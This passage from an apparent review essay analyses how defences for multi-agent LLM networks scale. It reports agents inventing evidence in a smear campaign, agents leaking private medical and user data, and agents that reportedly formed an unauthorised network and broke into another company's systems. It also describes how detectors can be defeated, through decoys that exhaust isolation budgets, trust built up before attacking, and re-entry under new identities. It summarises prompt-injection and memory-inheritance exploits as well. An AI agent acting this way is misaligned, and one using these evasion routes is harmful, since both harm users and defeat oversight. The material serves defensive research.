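The next table shows the attack success rate in the transfer test, with and without G-Safeguard. Wang and colleagues define this rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly. The first column of results shows the rate for the agents' opening answers, before they exchange any messages.

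| N | Opening answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 / 0 | 6.67 / 0 | 18.67 / 0 | 25.93 / 0 |
| 35 | 0 / 0 | 10.37 / 2.33 | 23.71 / 2.96 | 26.66 / 3.04 |
| 50 | 0 / 0 | 7.00 / 0 | 15.00 / 0 | 23.00 / 3.50 |
| 65 | 9.62 / 6.92 | 32.69 / 8.46 | 44.62 / 9.62 | 50.77 / 11.54 |
| 80 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 5.29 / 1.25 | 17.50 / 2.50 | 22.81 / 2.19 |

At every network size, G-Safeguard prevented between 85 and 100 per cent of the increase in errors over the three rounds after the opening answers, and this percentage did not fall steadily as the number of agents grew. This is direct evidence, from running language models, that a detector trained on 8 agents can be useful on 80.

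The results omit each network's topology and number of attackers, both of which matter for extrapolation. The percentages suggest that a fifth of the agents may have been attackers. For 50, 65 and 80 agents, all but one of the printed values correspond to whole numbers out of 200, 260 and 320, respectively. Those totals would result from putting five questions to 40, 52 and 64 honest agents, with the remaining fifth of each network as attackers. The values for 20 and 35 agents do not fit as well. If this inference is right, the test kept the attacker share roughly constant, which is the harder version of the test.

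It would also mean that each result is based on about five questions. One difficult question could then explain why the network of 65 did so much worse than the network of 80. Before the agents exchanged any messages, 25 of the 260 answers in the network of 65 were wrong (9.62 per cent), which is about as many as there would be if half the honest agents got a single question wrong.

The test also lasted only three rounds. In the undefended network of 50, the rate rose eight points between the second and third rounds, so its final level is unknown. G-Safeguard could weaken over time, as AgentSafe did between rounds five and fifty, and any weakening may take more rounds to appear in an 80-agent network than in an 8-agent one.

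### The conjecture about changing topologies

Wang and colleagues also suggest that, because G-Safeguard transfers across topologies and sizes, it should cope with topologies that change constantly, but they did not test this. Their experiments show that the detector works on several graphs with different patterns of links, not that it works on a single graph that changes during the run.

The design does allow for such changes. It can merge any number of past messages on a link, so two agents do not have to talk in every round. G-Safeguard also changes the graph when it cuts a suspect's links, and it kept working afterwards. However, the detector chooses those changes, and they only remove links. An attacker that could choose its own links might move to agents that had not yet seen its messages. A new member would also have no past writing from which G-Safeguard could build its embedding.

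### A budget of three removable agents

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks, which developers may not have. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations only. It adds random noise to the embeddings of some agents and teaches the detector to separate these agents from the rest. For each agent, BlindGuard combines the agent's own embedding, those of its neighbours and the average over the whole network. It then calculates each agent's average similarity to the others and isolates the three least similar.

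Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on networks of 20 and 50 agents, in which attackers had planted false information in agents' memories. Every test network had exactly three compromised agents. After three rounds, BlindGuard reduced the attack success rate from 29.51 to 5.57 per cent with 20 agents and from 20.92 to 3.76 per cent with 50, a reduction of about four fifths at both sizes.

With three attackers at each size, their share falls from 15 to 6 per cent. In the main tests it was probably 37.5 per cent, since the printed results fit networks of eight. This makes the larger networks easier for BlindGuard, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose there are a attackers among N agents. Any two honest agents have a similarity of 1, as do any two attackers, and an honest agent and an attacker have a lower similarity, s. The difference between an honest agent's average similarity to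 the network and an attacker's is then

(1 − 2a/N)(1 − s)

With three attackers, the first factor is 0.25 for 8 agents, 0.70 for 20 and 0.88 for 50. The attackers stand out more in a larger network because honest agents have more weight in the average. If the attacker share stayed at 37.5 per cent, the factor would be 0.25 at every size. At a share of one half, the difference would be zero.

The fixed limit of three isolations would also be too low for a larger network. At the same share of attackers, a network of 80 has 30, so even a perfect detector would leave 27 attackers among the remaining 77 agents, or 35 per cent. In a network with no attackers, the rule would isolate three honest agents, which is a serious loss for a team of eight but hardly noticeable among a thousand.

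Attackers could also exploit the budget by using decoys. Miao and colleagues tested an attack in which one compromised agent draws the detector's attention by writing something irrelevant while the others stay subtle. In the random topology, BlindGuard still reduced the attack success rate from 30.8 to 17.6 per cent. But the budget in this test was as large as the number of attackers, so BlindGuard could isolate the decoy and still have room for all the others. In a network with 30 attackers, three decoys could use up the whole budget.

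A threshold isolates every agent whose anomaly score is high enough, rather than a fixed number of agents. Miao and colleagues tested this on commonsense questions with two kinds of attack and four topologies. Averaged over these eight cases, the attack success rate was 33.3 per cent without a defence, 18.4 per cent with the threshold and 16.5 per cent with the budget of three. BlindGuard therefore keeps most of its benefit when the number of attackers is unknown. This would matter most in the larger networks, but the published results for those networks use the budget.

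XG-Guard, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, has the same budget. It compares each agent with the average theme of the conversation, using both whole responses and individual words, so it can show which words made an agent look suspicious. Pan and colleagues estimate that its running time grows in proportion to the number of agents and links if responses stay the same length. Their experiments do not vary N, so they do not test whether accuracy holds as N grows.

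Both papers report detection as AUC, normally the probability that a random attacker gets a higher score than a random honest agent. Nearly all of the two detectors' values match a simpler calculation that counts the three isolated agents as detected, over 60 networks of three attackers and five honest agents each. On this reading, BlindGuard's AUC of 80.00 for prompt attacks on commonsense questions in a chain means that it found 75 per cent of the attackers and isolated 15 per cent of the honest agents. XG-Guard's 87.11, in its own run of the same test, means that it found 84 per cent and isolated about 10 per cent. When a detector isolates as many agents as there are attackers, it isolates one honest agent for each attacker it misses.

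Comparing agents with the network average also assumes that honest agents resemble one another. This is reasonable when all of them answer the same question. When several hundred agents divide up the work, an honest agent checking a contract would look unusual among agents writing code. A detector could compare agents with others in the same role, but the tests with 20 and 50 agents do not show how well that would work.

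A new kind of attack may be a bigger problem than a larger network. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, where its AUC was between 59.56 and 64.00. By the same reading, it found 49 to 55 per cent of the attackers, compared with 37.5 per cent for picking three of the eight agents at random. BlindGuard found 67 to 73 per cent. In some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in a chain faced attacks through their tools, the attack success rate after three rounds was 20.83 per cent without the defence and 29.16 per cent with it.

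### False alarms among many honest agents

A detector that flags every agent scoring above a threshold can wrongly flag more honest agents as the network grows, even if its accuracy stays the same.

T-Guard, another defence that detects attackers in agent networks, has published average rates of 93.95 per cent for detection and 3.45 per cent for false positives. The table below treats these as rates per agent, so an attacker has a 93.95 per cent chance of being flagged and an honest agent a 3.45 per cent chance. If the averages count whole runs or single messages instead, the table's results do not apply to T-Guard. The table also assumes one attacker and one check of every agent.

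| N | Attackers correctly flagged | Honest agents wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 3.4 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 34.5 | Under 3% |

An operator who investigated every alarm would usually find an attacker in the network of six, but would have to investigate about 38 alarms to find each attacker in the network of a thousand. Keeping 84 per cent of alarms correct in the larger network would require a false-positive rate of 0.017 per cent, about 200 times lower.

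The decline comes from the falling share of attackers, not from network size itself. With one attacker for every six agents, about 84 per cent of alarms are correct at any size. A detector's alarms are therefore least reliable in the fixed-number test, even though that test makes a large network look safer.

Repeated checks make the problem worse. If an honest agent has an independent 3.45 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged in each round, it has a 30 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in ten rounds. A defence that permanently isolates suspects could lose about that share of its honest agents. In practice, the errors are probably not independent, since the defence may flag an agent with an unusual role every time and never flag a typical one.

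### Repairing the source of an attack

Isolating agents also removes their useful work, so *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair them instead. It builds a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round, so that a harmful answer can be traced back to earlier messages, memories or tool outputs. A graph neural network estimates the risk of each node from the agent's response alone. Starting at the three riskiest nodes, a small language model follows the links and selects which nodes to examine next and when to stop. A larger model then checks which of the collected nodes are harmful. PropGuard corrects the earliest harmful nodes, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory, and reruns everything that depended on them.

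In random networks with prompt attacks on commonsense questions, PropGuard reduced the share of compromised agents from 44.7 to 18.3 per cent, while G-Safeguard reduced it to 27.3 per cent. The whole system resisted the attack on 83.3 per cent of tasks with PropGuard and 75.0 per cent with G-Safeguard. When Yan and colleagues replaced PropGuard's repair step with cutting links, the system resisted the attack on 76.7 per cent of tasks, so part of PropGuard's advantage comes from keeping honest agents connected.

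The three starting points limit PropGuard less than the budget of three limits BlindGuard, because PropGuard's search can continue to other agents. In one of the two worked examples, all three starting points were honest agents, but the search still found every attacker. Yan and colleagues tried one to five starting points and found that the benefit levelled off, which they explain by saying that there may be more starting points than real sources. This is likely in a group of eight with three attackers, as in their other worked example. A network of several hundred agents could have many separate outbreaks, and three starting points might then reach only some of them.

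Yan and colleagues also varied the number of agents and report that PropGuard's performance remained stable. How much work a repair takes would still depend heavily on the topology. In a complete graph, a source in the opening round affects every agent in every later round, so repair means rerunning most of the task, with up to 100 new responses per later round if there are 100 agents. In a chain where messages cross one link per round, the same source affects at most one more agent each round.

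### Local defences

All the detectors so far need a central observer that can read what every agent writes, which is a strong requirement when the agents belong to different organisations. The extra computation is a smaller obstacle, at least in small networks. Miao and colleagues measured 0.53 minutes for three rounds without BlindGuard and 0.56 minutes with it. BlindGuard compares every pair of agents, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 28 for 8 agents to 499,500 for 1,000. With embeddings of about 500 numbers, these comparisons become the largest part of its scoring computation only above roughly 500 agents.

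Local defences examine one message or one agent at a time, without seeing the whole network. Yan and colleagues compared several of them with the graph-based methods. Challenger has agents question the answers they receive. Inspector adds an agent that reads and corrects messages in transit. Qwen3Guard is a language model trained to recognise harmful content. The table shows the share of compromised agents in random networks.

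| Defence | Prompt attack, commonsense questions | Tool attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 48.3% |
| AgentSafe | 45.3% | 25.0% |
| Challenger | 49.3% | 35.0% |
| Inspector | 36.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 25.3% | 19.7% |
| G-Safeguard | 27.3% | 25.3% |
| PropGuard | 18.3% | 7.3% |

The local methods do best against tool attacks, probably because a request for an agent to reveal personal data looks suspicious on its own. Against wrong answers backed by plausible arguments, which do not look suspicious on their own, AgentSafe and Challenger were no better than having no defence.

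The accuracy of a message filter should carry over fairly well to a larger network, because the filter has the same task at any size. False alarms also matter less, since blocking one honest message out of 99 does little harm. But the filter may have to check far more messages, and its effect on spread depends on the number of links. In the earlier example with a strength of 0.15 per link, a filter that stops nine out of ten transmissions lowers the reproduction number in a complete graph of 100 agents from 14.9 to 1.5, which is still above the threshold of 1. The same filter would leave a network of six far below that threshold.

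Abedini and colleagues suggest trust-weighting, a gentler local defence in which agents give less weight to neighbours that are likely to be attackers. Its effect can be estimated with the Friedkin–Johnsen equation. In the earlier example of a complete graph with six agents and one attacker, honest agents settled at 0.64, where 1 is the attacker's answer. If they gave the attacker a tenth of the weight of an honest neighbour, they would settle at 0.18. With 100 agents and 17 attackers, the same change would lower the result from 0.61 to 0.15. In this model, trust-weighting works about as well in the large network as in the small one, provided that agents recognise the attackers equally well in both.

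This condition becomes harder to meet as networks grow. In a complete graph, each agent needs a trust score for every other agent, which makes 30 scores for six agents and 9,900 for 100. If agents meet in random pairs, an agent in a network of a thousand meets any given partner only about once in a thousand rounds, so it has almost no experience on which to base a score. Trust-weighting also cannot protect the outer agents of a star if the weights they give their neighbours always add up to 1. Their only neighbour is the hub, so it receives all the weight however little they trust it. They would have to shift some of that weight to their own opinion. Abedini and colleagues' networks had at most eight agents, so these larger cases are predictions from the equation.

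### Dense networks with a defence

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, undefended networks with many links often did worse, especially with two attackers. In the evaluation of T-Guard, by contrast, the defended network that did best was the mesh, in which agents have many direct links. The results of Wang and colleagues help explain how both can be true. The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds of prompt attacks, without and with G-Safeguard, averaged over their five language models. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects.

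| Topology | Commonsense: undefended / defended | MMLU: undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 47.6 / 29.3 | 37.5 / 16.2 |
| Tree | 48.4 / 30.8 | 32.8 / 16.0 |
| Star | 55.3 / 29.4 | 36.5 / 15.1 |
| Random | 53.9 / 29.4 | 42.9 / 14.5 |

Wang and colleagues class the star and the random graph as highly connected. The random graph was the worst topology on MMLU without a defence, ten points behind the tree, but had the lowest rate of the four with the defence. The defended topologies differ by less than two points on either set of questions, too little to rank them, but the defence clearly removed most of the disadvantage of having more links.

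Dense networks also tolerate a detector's mistakes better, and this advantage grows with N. If a defence isolates an honest agent in the middle of a chain, it splits the chain in two. If there is one attacker and each honest agent has a 3.45 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of isolating at least one honest agent is 16 per cent in a chain of six and 97 per cent in a chain of 100. In a complete graph, the remaining agents can still reach one another directly. A star lies between the two, since losing an outer agent matters little but losing the hub stops all communication.

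The case for a defended mesh depends on how early the detector acts. The attackers in these tests argue for the wrong answer from the start, so G-Safeguard can cut them off after the opening answers, before their messages have much effect. An attacker that behaved normally for several rounds would get at least one round to send its message. That message would reach 99 agents at once in a complete graph of 100, but only one or two in a chain. Against such an attacker, a dense network is safer only if few agents change their answer after a single message, or if the defence can also repair those that do.

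## Networks whose members and links change during a run

Most networks tested so far keep the same members and links throughout a run, except where safeguards such as G-Safeguard remove links. Real systems can change in several other ways.

Agents can join and leave a network during a run. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that replaces a compromised agent with a clean copy. Agents can also create other agents. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what these subagents inherit from the agent that created them.

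A program can choose the links for each task. *OFA-MAS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trains a model that turns a task description into a communication graph. Agents can also choose their own contacts. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng et al., 2026) presents controllers for small power grids that each decide when to connect to the others. In 2026, language-model agents also formed a network of their own.

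A graph from OFA-MAS changes only between tasks, whereas in the other cases the network can change during a run.

### From a task description to a graph

OFA-MAS first converts the task description into an embedding. A small neural network turns this embedding into a list of numbers that guides every later step. OFA-MAS also converts the descriptions of the available roles, such as analyst, programmer and inspector, into embeddings.

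It then builds the graph one agent at a time. At each step, it picks a role for the next agent, based on the task and the graph so far. For every agent already in the graph, it then decides whether that agent should send messages to the new one. The probability of a graph G for a task Q is the product of the probabilities of all these choices:

P(G | Q) = Π_t [ P(v_t | G_<t, Q) · Π_j P(e_j→t | v_t, G_<t, Q) ]

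Here v_t is the role added at step t, G_<t is the graph before that step, and e_j→t indicates whether the earlier agent j has a link to the new agent. For a programming task, the generator might start with an analyst, add a programmer that reads the analyst's messages, and finish with an inspector that reads messages from both. The generator makes 15 decisions about links for a graph of six agents and 4,950 for a graph of 100.

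Li and colleagues trained the generator in three stages, first on common graph shapes, then on a dataset of paired tasks and graphs that a language model had generated, and finally on graphs that had performed well in experiments.

The generator searches for the most probable graph given the task and the available roles. This objective has no separate term for safety. Safety could still influence the result if someone had selected the training graphs partly for their resistance to attack. However, Li and colleagues describe the best topology as one that applies the right expertise at the right moment, which is a standard of performance.

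The order in which OFA-MAS adds agents also limits how far a compromise can spread, because links run only from earlier agents to later ones. A compromised analyst at the start could influence the whole team, while a compromised inspector at the end could influence no other agent, though it might still spoil the final answer.

When a generator picks the topology for each task, a safety test on one topology covers only some of the tasks. Suppose a generator picks a chain for 80 per cent of factual questions and a star for the rest. If Yu and colleagues' results with one attacker apply, the honest agents' average accuracy would be 80.7 per cent. An attacker who could word every question so that the generator picked a star would reduce accuracy to 66.8 per cent without making either topology less safe. *FlowSteer*, which Yang and colleagues reviewed, studies attacks that use prompts alone to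 steer how a system plans its workflow.

### The order of contacts

When links change, a message can follow them only in the order they appear. In a chain of six agents where only one link is open in each round, a compromise that starts with the leftmost agent can reach all five others in five rounds if the links open from left to right. It reaches only one if they open from right to left, because the links further along have already closed. A diagram of all the links used during the run would show the same chain in both cases.

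A compromise can also spread much further when agents change partners than when they keep the same ones. Gu and colleagues studied agents paired at random, with one partner each per round. If the pairs never changed, a compromise could reach only the first carrier's partner. If the pairs change every round, transmission is certain and no agent recovers, their equation gives about 34 rounds for the compromise to reach half of one million agents. In every round, the fixed and changing networks have the same number of links and a largest eigenvalue of 1, and a researcher who looked at one round at a time could not tell them apart.

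### Who counts as a member

Some security claims state the share of malicious agents that a system can tolerate. Yang and colleagues argue that when membership can change, such a claim is incomplete without admission and identity rules that define who counts as a member. The rules must also cover how newly created or short-lived agents inherit trust.

An example from classical fault-tolerance research shows why. Suppose f members of a group are faulty and may tell different lies to different members. Without signed messages, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members in all for the honest ones to be sure of reaching agreement.

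In a group of n members, the f faulty ones may never reply, so an honest member has to decide after n − f replies. But the missing replies may be from honest members that are slow, and then f of the replies it already has may be false. The true replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

A network of ten agents can therefore tolerate three faulty ones. The table shows what happens to this guarantee when membership changes, assuming that each new agent is faulty or honest like the agent that created it.

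| Change to a group of 10 with 3 faulty agents | Faulty agents | Total | Faulty agents that this total tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| One faulty agent creates one more | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Each faulty agent creates two more | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Every agent creates two more | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| One honest agent leaves | 3 | 9 | 2 |

If each of the three faulty agents in a group of ten creates two more faulty agents, nine of the 16 agents are faulty, but a group of that size tolerates only five. Adding just one faulty agent to the original ten, or removing one honest agent, is enough to break the guarantee. If all ten agents create two more of their own kind, the guarantee holds because the faulty share stays at 30 per cent.

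Giving an agent and all its descendants a single shared vote would prevent some of this. Creating more agents would gain the attacker no extra votes, and the vote would still count three faulty members out of ten. The attacker would need new members from outside, so the guarantee would depend on who may join. If anyone could register, an attacker facing seven honest agents would need only four accounts to break the guarantee. The rule protects only the vote, since the extra agents could still send messages, use tools and spread a compromise.

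Even with fixed membership, meeting the classical bound is not enough for language models. In the theory, an honest member stays honest whatever it reads, but an honest language model can be persuaded, which in effect adds a faulty member. In Yu and colleagues' complete graph of six agents, one attacker lowered the others' accuracy on facts by 13 points, although six agents are enough to tolerate one faulty member. Those agents were not following a fault-tolerant protocol, so the result does not contradict the theorem, but it does show that having enough honest members is not sufficient by itself.

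### What a new agent inherits

Cai and colleagues model a system as a tree in which the main agent is the root and each of the other agents has exactly one parent. A new agent may receive all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. If every agent passes on its full memory, a malicious instruction in the main agent's memory reaches every descendant, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade any of them to accept it.

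In OpenClaw, a subagent that holds a continuing conversation receives the parent's chat history and tool settings. By default, subagents don't get the tool for creating further agents, so the copying should stop after one generation.

Creating agents raises the reproduction number. Suppose a compromised agent compromises 0.6 others on average through its messages. In a large network with fixed membership, an outbreak would reach 2.5 agents on average before ending. If each compromised agent also creates 0.5 agents that inherit its memory, the reproduction number is 1.1 and the outbreak can keep growing. Because the outbreak creates new compromised agents, it can continue after all the original agents are compromised.

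Copied memory also makes repair harder. A child receives a snapshot of its parent's memory, and later changes to the original don't reach it. If a parent with a malicious instruction in its memory creates three children, and an operator then deletes the instruction from the parent, all three children still have it. A new safety instruction given to the parent doesn't reach them either. A test that checked only the original agents would wrongly record a full recovery.

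A compromised child can also reduce the number of honest agents. In OpenClaw, an instruction in a message can be enough to make a subagent with a continuing conversation terminate another subagent of the same parent, which could be one that checks the others' work. Hermes and Agent Zero, the other two frameworks that Cai and colleagues examined, create only single-task agents, so they lack one of the conditions for this attack.

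The last weakness is that subagents receive far more tools than their task requires, including the ability to run system commands. Cai and colleagues demonstrated all four weaknesses with working exploits on a standard OpenClaw installation and confirmed them with models from five other vendors. The weaknesses persisted when the model changed, which is good evidence that the framework causes them. The exploits do not show how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

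Cai and colleagues propose three remedies. A central registry would record which tools a new agent may use and which agents it may terminate, and nobody could change the entry later. Parent agents would label parts of their memory by sensitivity and pass on only what the child agent's role allows. A shared log would list deleted memories, and child agents would check it before acting on an inherited memory. The labels help only if they are accurate, a problem that Cai and colleagues leave to future work. The log can't protect child agents from a malicious instruction until someone has found it.

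### Newcomers and returning agents

A defence that judges agents by their behaviour needs time to observe them. Suppose it needs ten rounds of messages. In a fixed group, every member has a long enough record after the tenth round. In a group that agents join at a steady rate, about 10 per cent of members at any time have too short a record if each agent stays for 100 rounds, and about half do if each stays for 20.

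DynaTrust avoids the wait by giving every agent full trust at the start. Its trust score is

T = α / (α + β)

where α grows with each safe action and β with each unsafe one. An unsafe action counts much more than a safe one, and DynaTrust removes an agent when its score falls below a threshold, for example 0.3.

Suppose α starts at 1 and β at 0, and each safe action adds 1 to α while each unsafe one adds 10 to β. DynaTrust then removes a newcomer after one unsafe action, an agent with 20 prior safe actions after five, and an agent with 100 after 24. A patient attacker can therefore build a long clean record and take more unsafe actions before being removed. DynaTrust partly makes up for this by checking each instruction separately, so it can block an unsafe action without removing the agent.

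An attacker that returns under a new identity is no longer linked to its past behaviour. Suppose a defence removes every attacker after three rounds on average, and the attacker needs one round to come back. The defence catches every identity, but the attacker is still active in 75 per cent of rounds. With fixed membership, the same defence would look perfect after the first few rounds.

New identities could also influence DynaTrust's decisions. Agents with relevant expertise and high trust scores vote on doubtful instructions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated malicious group could dominate the vote. If outsiders could join with full trust, an attacker could assemble such a group quickly. Starting newcomers with low trust would prevent this, but honest newcomers would then have little influence at first.

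### Experiments that changed the network

Few experiments have changed the members or links of a language-model network during a safety test. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, only two of the 44 evaluations allowed membership to change. The table covers changes in both links and membership.

| Experiment | Change during the run | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | New random pairs every round | 256 to about 1,050,000 | Over 90% of agents compromised in the main runs |
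| Wang and colleagues | Suspects lose their outgoing links | 20 to 80 in the size test | 85 to 100% of the increase in errors prevented |
| Miao and colleagues | The defence isolates three suspects | 20 and 50 in the size test | Attack success rate reduced by about four fifths |
| Li and colleagues, DynaTrust | A clean copy replaces a compromised agent | Not stated | 92.4% of attacks blocked |
| Cai and colleagues | Agents create subagents | A main agent and its subagents | Working exploits for four weaknesses |

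Ma and colleagues also paired 128 agents at random, and Pan and colleagues isolated three suspects in the same way as Miao and colleagues. No new agents joined in any experiment known to have more than a handful of agents. Links in these experiments changed at random or because a defence removed them, so an attacker could not choose its contacts. None of the experiments tested an attacker that returned under a new identity.

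The DynaTrust experiments come closest to a working system with changing membership. Li and colleagues used four multi-agent frameworks, each with five language models. The agents wrote and checked code together. Some coding agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then passed on harmful instructions or code. About one task in six contained an attack.

DynaTrust blocked 92.4 per cent of the attacks on average, compared with 48.7 per cent for AgentShield, an earlier defence. With DynaTrust, the system completed 84.9 per cent of the harmless tasks, close to the 85.4 per cent it completed without a defence. A stricter version that isolated agents after a single violation blocked 94.8 per cent of attacks but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 66.5 per cent.

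In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the compromised coding agent's trust score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. It fell below the threshold only at turn 69, when the agent had been a member for more than two thirds of the run. A clean copy then replaced the agent, reached a score of about 0.95 within three turns, and blocked another attack at turn 89.

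These results don't show how much replacing agents contributed. Li and colleagues tested the first check alone, the vote alone, and the full system without the trust history, but not the full system without replacement. The replacement is a copy that keeps the old agent's role and discards only its memory, so it would probably share any fault in the role instructions or the model's weights.

### When change makes a network safer

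Frequently replacing agents can stop an outbreak if the new agents start with a clean memory. In Gu and colleagues' equation, a compromise dies out when the recovery rate γ is more than half the transmission rate β, so with β = 0.8, γ must be above 0.4. If agents stay for two rounds on average, replacement alone gives a γ of 0.5, and the outbreak ends. If they stay for ten rounds, γ is only 0.1 and the compromise spreads.

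If the new agents copied their predecessors' memory, replacement would add nothing to γ. Cai and colleagues therefore describe agents with narrow, task-specific prompts as a partial natural barrier. Such an agent can still inherit a malicious instruction if the prompt includes the affected part of the parent's memory, or read it later from a shared file. An agent without its parent's memory may also lack information it needs for the task.

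Changing links can help too. *SafeSieve*, also in Yang and colleagues' review, gradually removes links, and other defences reduce the influence of agents with a poor record. Yang and colleagues caution that such changes limit only future influence. The changes don't undo a decision the group has already made or remove false information from its memory.

### Proofs of safety when links switch

Control engineers have proved that some systems remain safe while their links change. In the design by Wei and colleagues, each agent controls part of a physical system, such as one of four connected power grids, and keeps an estimate of the state of the whole. The model for the proof is

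dx/dt = A·x + B·u + w

where x is the state of the system, u is the agents' control actions and w is outside disturbance. The designers know the matrices A and B and an upper limit on w. They prove that if the system starts inside a certain safe region, it stays there as long as the agents' estimation errors remain below a threshold.

An agent that disconnects has only its own measurements, so its error can grow. Each agent therefore calculates an upper limit on its error and reconnects in time to keep the error below the threshold. For N agents, the number of calculations that depend on the topology is proportional to N, compared with 2^N in an earlier version. With 20 agents, that is roughly 20 calculations instead of a million.

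In *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add a safety margin to the rule for disconnecting. An agent reconnects when the upper limit on its error reaches a threshold, but it disconnects only when that limit is below a stricter threshold for itself and every agent it can reach. In a simulation with four water tanks, the agents spent most of the run disconnected, and the tanks stayed within their safe limits.

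In *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) study moving agents, such as robots, that can communicate only when close together. A sudden loss of a link could make the calculations change abruptly, so their controller reduces the link's effect smoothly as two agents move apart. They prove that the agents avoid collisions, stay connected as a group and reach their target area.

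Such proofs are not available for language-model agents. Nobody has an exact equation for how one message affects the next, or an upper limit on how much a single message can change an agent's behaviour. The Friedkin–Johnsen equation fits agents' opinions well in some experiments, but a good fit does not guarantee that the error stays below a threshold. The control proofs also assume a fixed set of agents, so they cover changes in links but not in membership.

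In the control models, messages contain noise but no deliberate lies, so connecting to others helps an agent correct its errors. Between language-model agents, a link can carry an attack as well as a correction. A rule that reconnects an agent whenever it becomes uncertain could therefore connect it to an attacker just when the agent is easiest to persuade.

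## What large running networks have shown

Accounts from 2026 describe two networks of more than a hundred language-model agents that ran for days or weeks while the agents chose whom to contact. Microsoft built one as an internal platform, and its researchers deliberately attacked it. Agents at OpenAI formed the other without permission and used it to break into another company's systems.

### Microsoft's platform

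Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested a platform with more than 100 agents, running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Each agent acted for a human user, and a timer woke it every few minutes, so it could act without being asked. Agents could post, comment and vote in a public forum, send direct messages, arrange meetings, pay one another and trade in a marketplace. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of conversation history.

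The platform had some basic safeguards. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, could make only a limited number of tool calls, and lost access to some tools if they had poor ratings.

The first attack tested how far a single message could travel. The attacker sent it to one agent, with instructions to reveal private data and pass the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 language model calls, at the expense of the agents' users.

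This result comes from six agents, although the platform had over 100. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that single malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents. It gives the same duration and number of calls as the six-agent test, so this is probably the same test, with the size of the platform mistaken for the size of the test group.

In a group of 100 agents, the message might have circulated for longer, because it would keep reaching agents with a full allowance instead of returning to ones that had already used part of theirs, as it did with six. If the message visited all agents equally often and each visit took equally long, twelve minutes for six agents would become 200 minutes for 100. The message would still spread slowly, as in a chain, because each agent passed it to only one other. Reaching all 100 agents would take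 at least 99 passes, and if agents picked recipients at random, 99 passes would reach only about 64 of them.

In the second attack, a smear campaign, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and encouraged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents made up supporting evidence, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. Comments and votes made the post more visible, which brought in more comments and votes. Small tests with fixed links have no such feedback, because each agent reads the same neighbours whatever anyone writes.

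In the third attack, an attacker used three accounts, which needed only ordinary registration, to contact an agent about an invented audit. Each account named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Three accounts are less than 3 per cent of such a platform, but they were the only sources the victim consulted. The attacker's share of a whole network can therefore be a poor guide to its share of what a particular agent reads.

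In the fourth, the attacker asked one agent to find out about another. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, collected private medical details and passed them back. Because the first agent had reworded the request, the second saw no sign of the attacker.

Microsoft Research points out that tests of single agents cannot reproduce any of these failures. However, most of the failures can occur with fewer than a hundred agents. The last column of the table is an estimate based on how each attack worked.

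| Failure | Agents known to have taken part | Fewest agents that could show it, apart from the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| A message that spreads itself | 6 | 2 |
| A smear campaign | 42 commenters | Several |
| False confirmation | Each victim, with three attacker accounts | 1 |
| Questions through an intermediary | 2 | 2 |

Only the smear campaign visibly depended on having many agents. The other three problems could have appeared in a team of six agents, if those agents had private data, direct messages and a way for strangers to join.

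### Signs of resistance

A few agents became more cautious without being specifically told to. One had only a general instruction to protect its user's private data, but began posting regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later used the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted the same norms before anyone attacked them.

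The same forum therefore spread both the false accusation and the warnings. This makes attacks on a running network hard to compare, since early attacks can change how agents respond to later ones. A success rate averaged over several weeks would depend on when the attacks took place. Small tests that start every run with empty memories avoid this problem but cannot show agents learning from an attack.

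Microsoft Research describes the change as an early sign and gives no success rates from before and after the manifesto. Some agents that repeated its wording might have refused anyway, and repeated attacks may have become easier to recognise.

### Resistant models in a market

Microsoft had previously tested agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable there to prompt injection, an attack that places malicious instructions in text an agent reads, but the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "nearly immune". They report that even GPT-5 struggled on the platform, and they attribute the difference to the move to a network.

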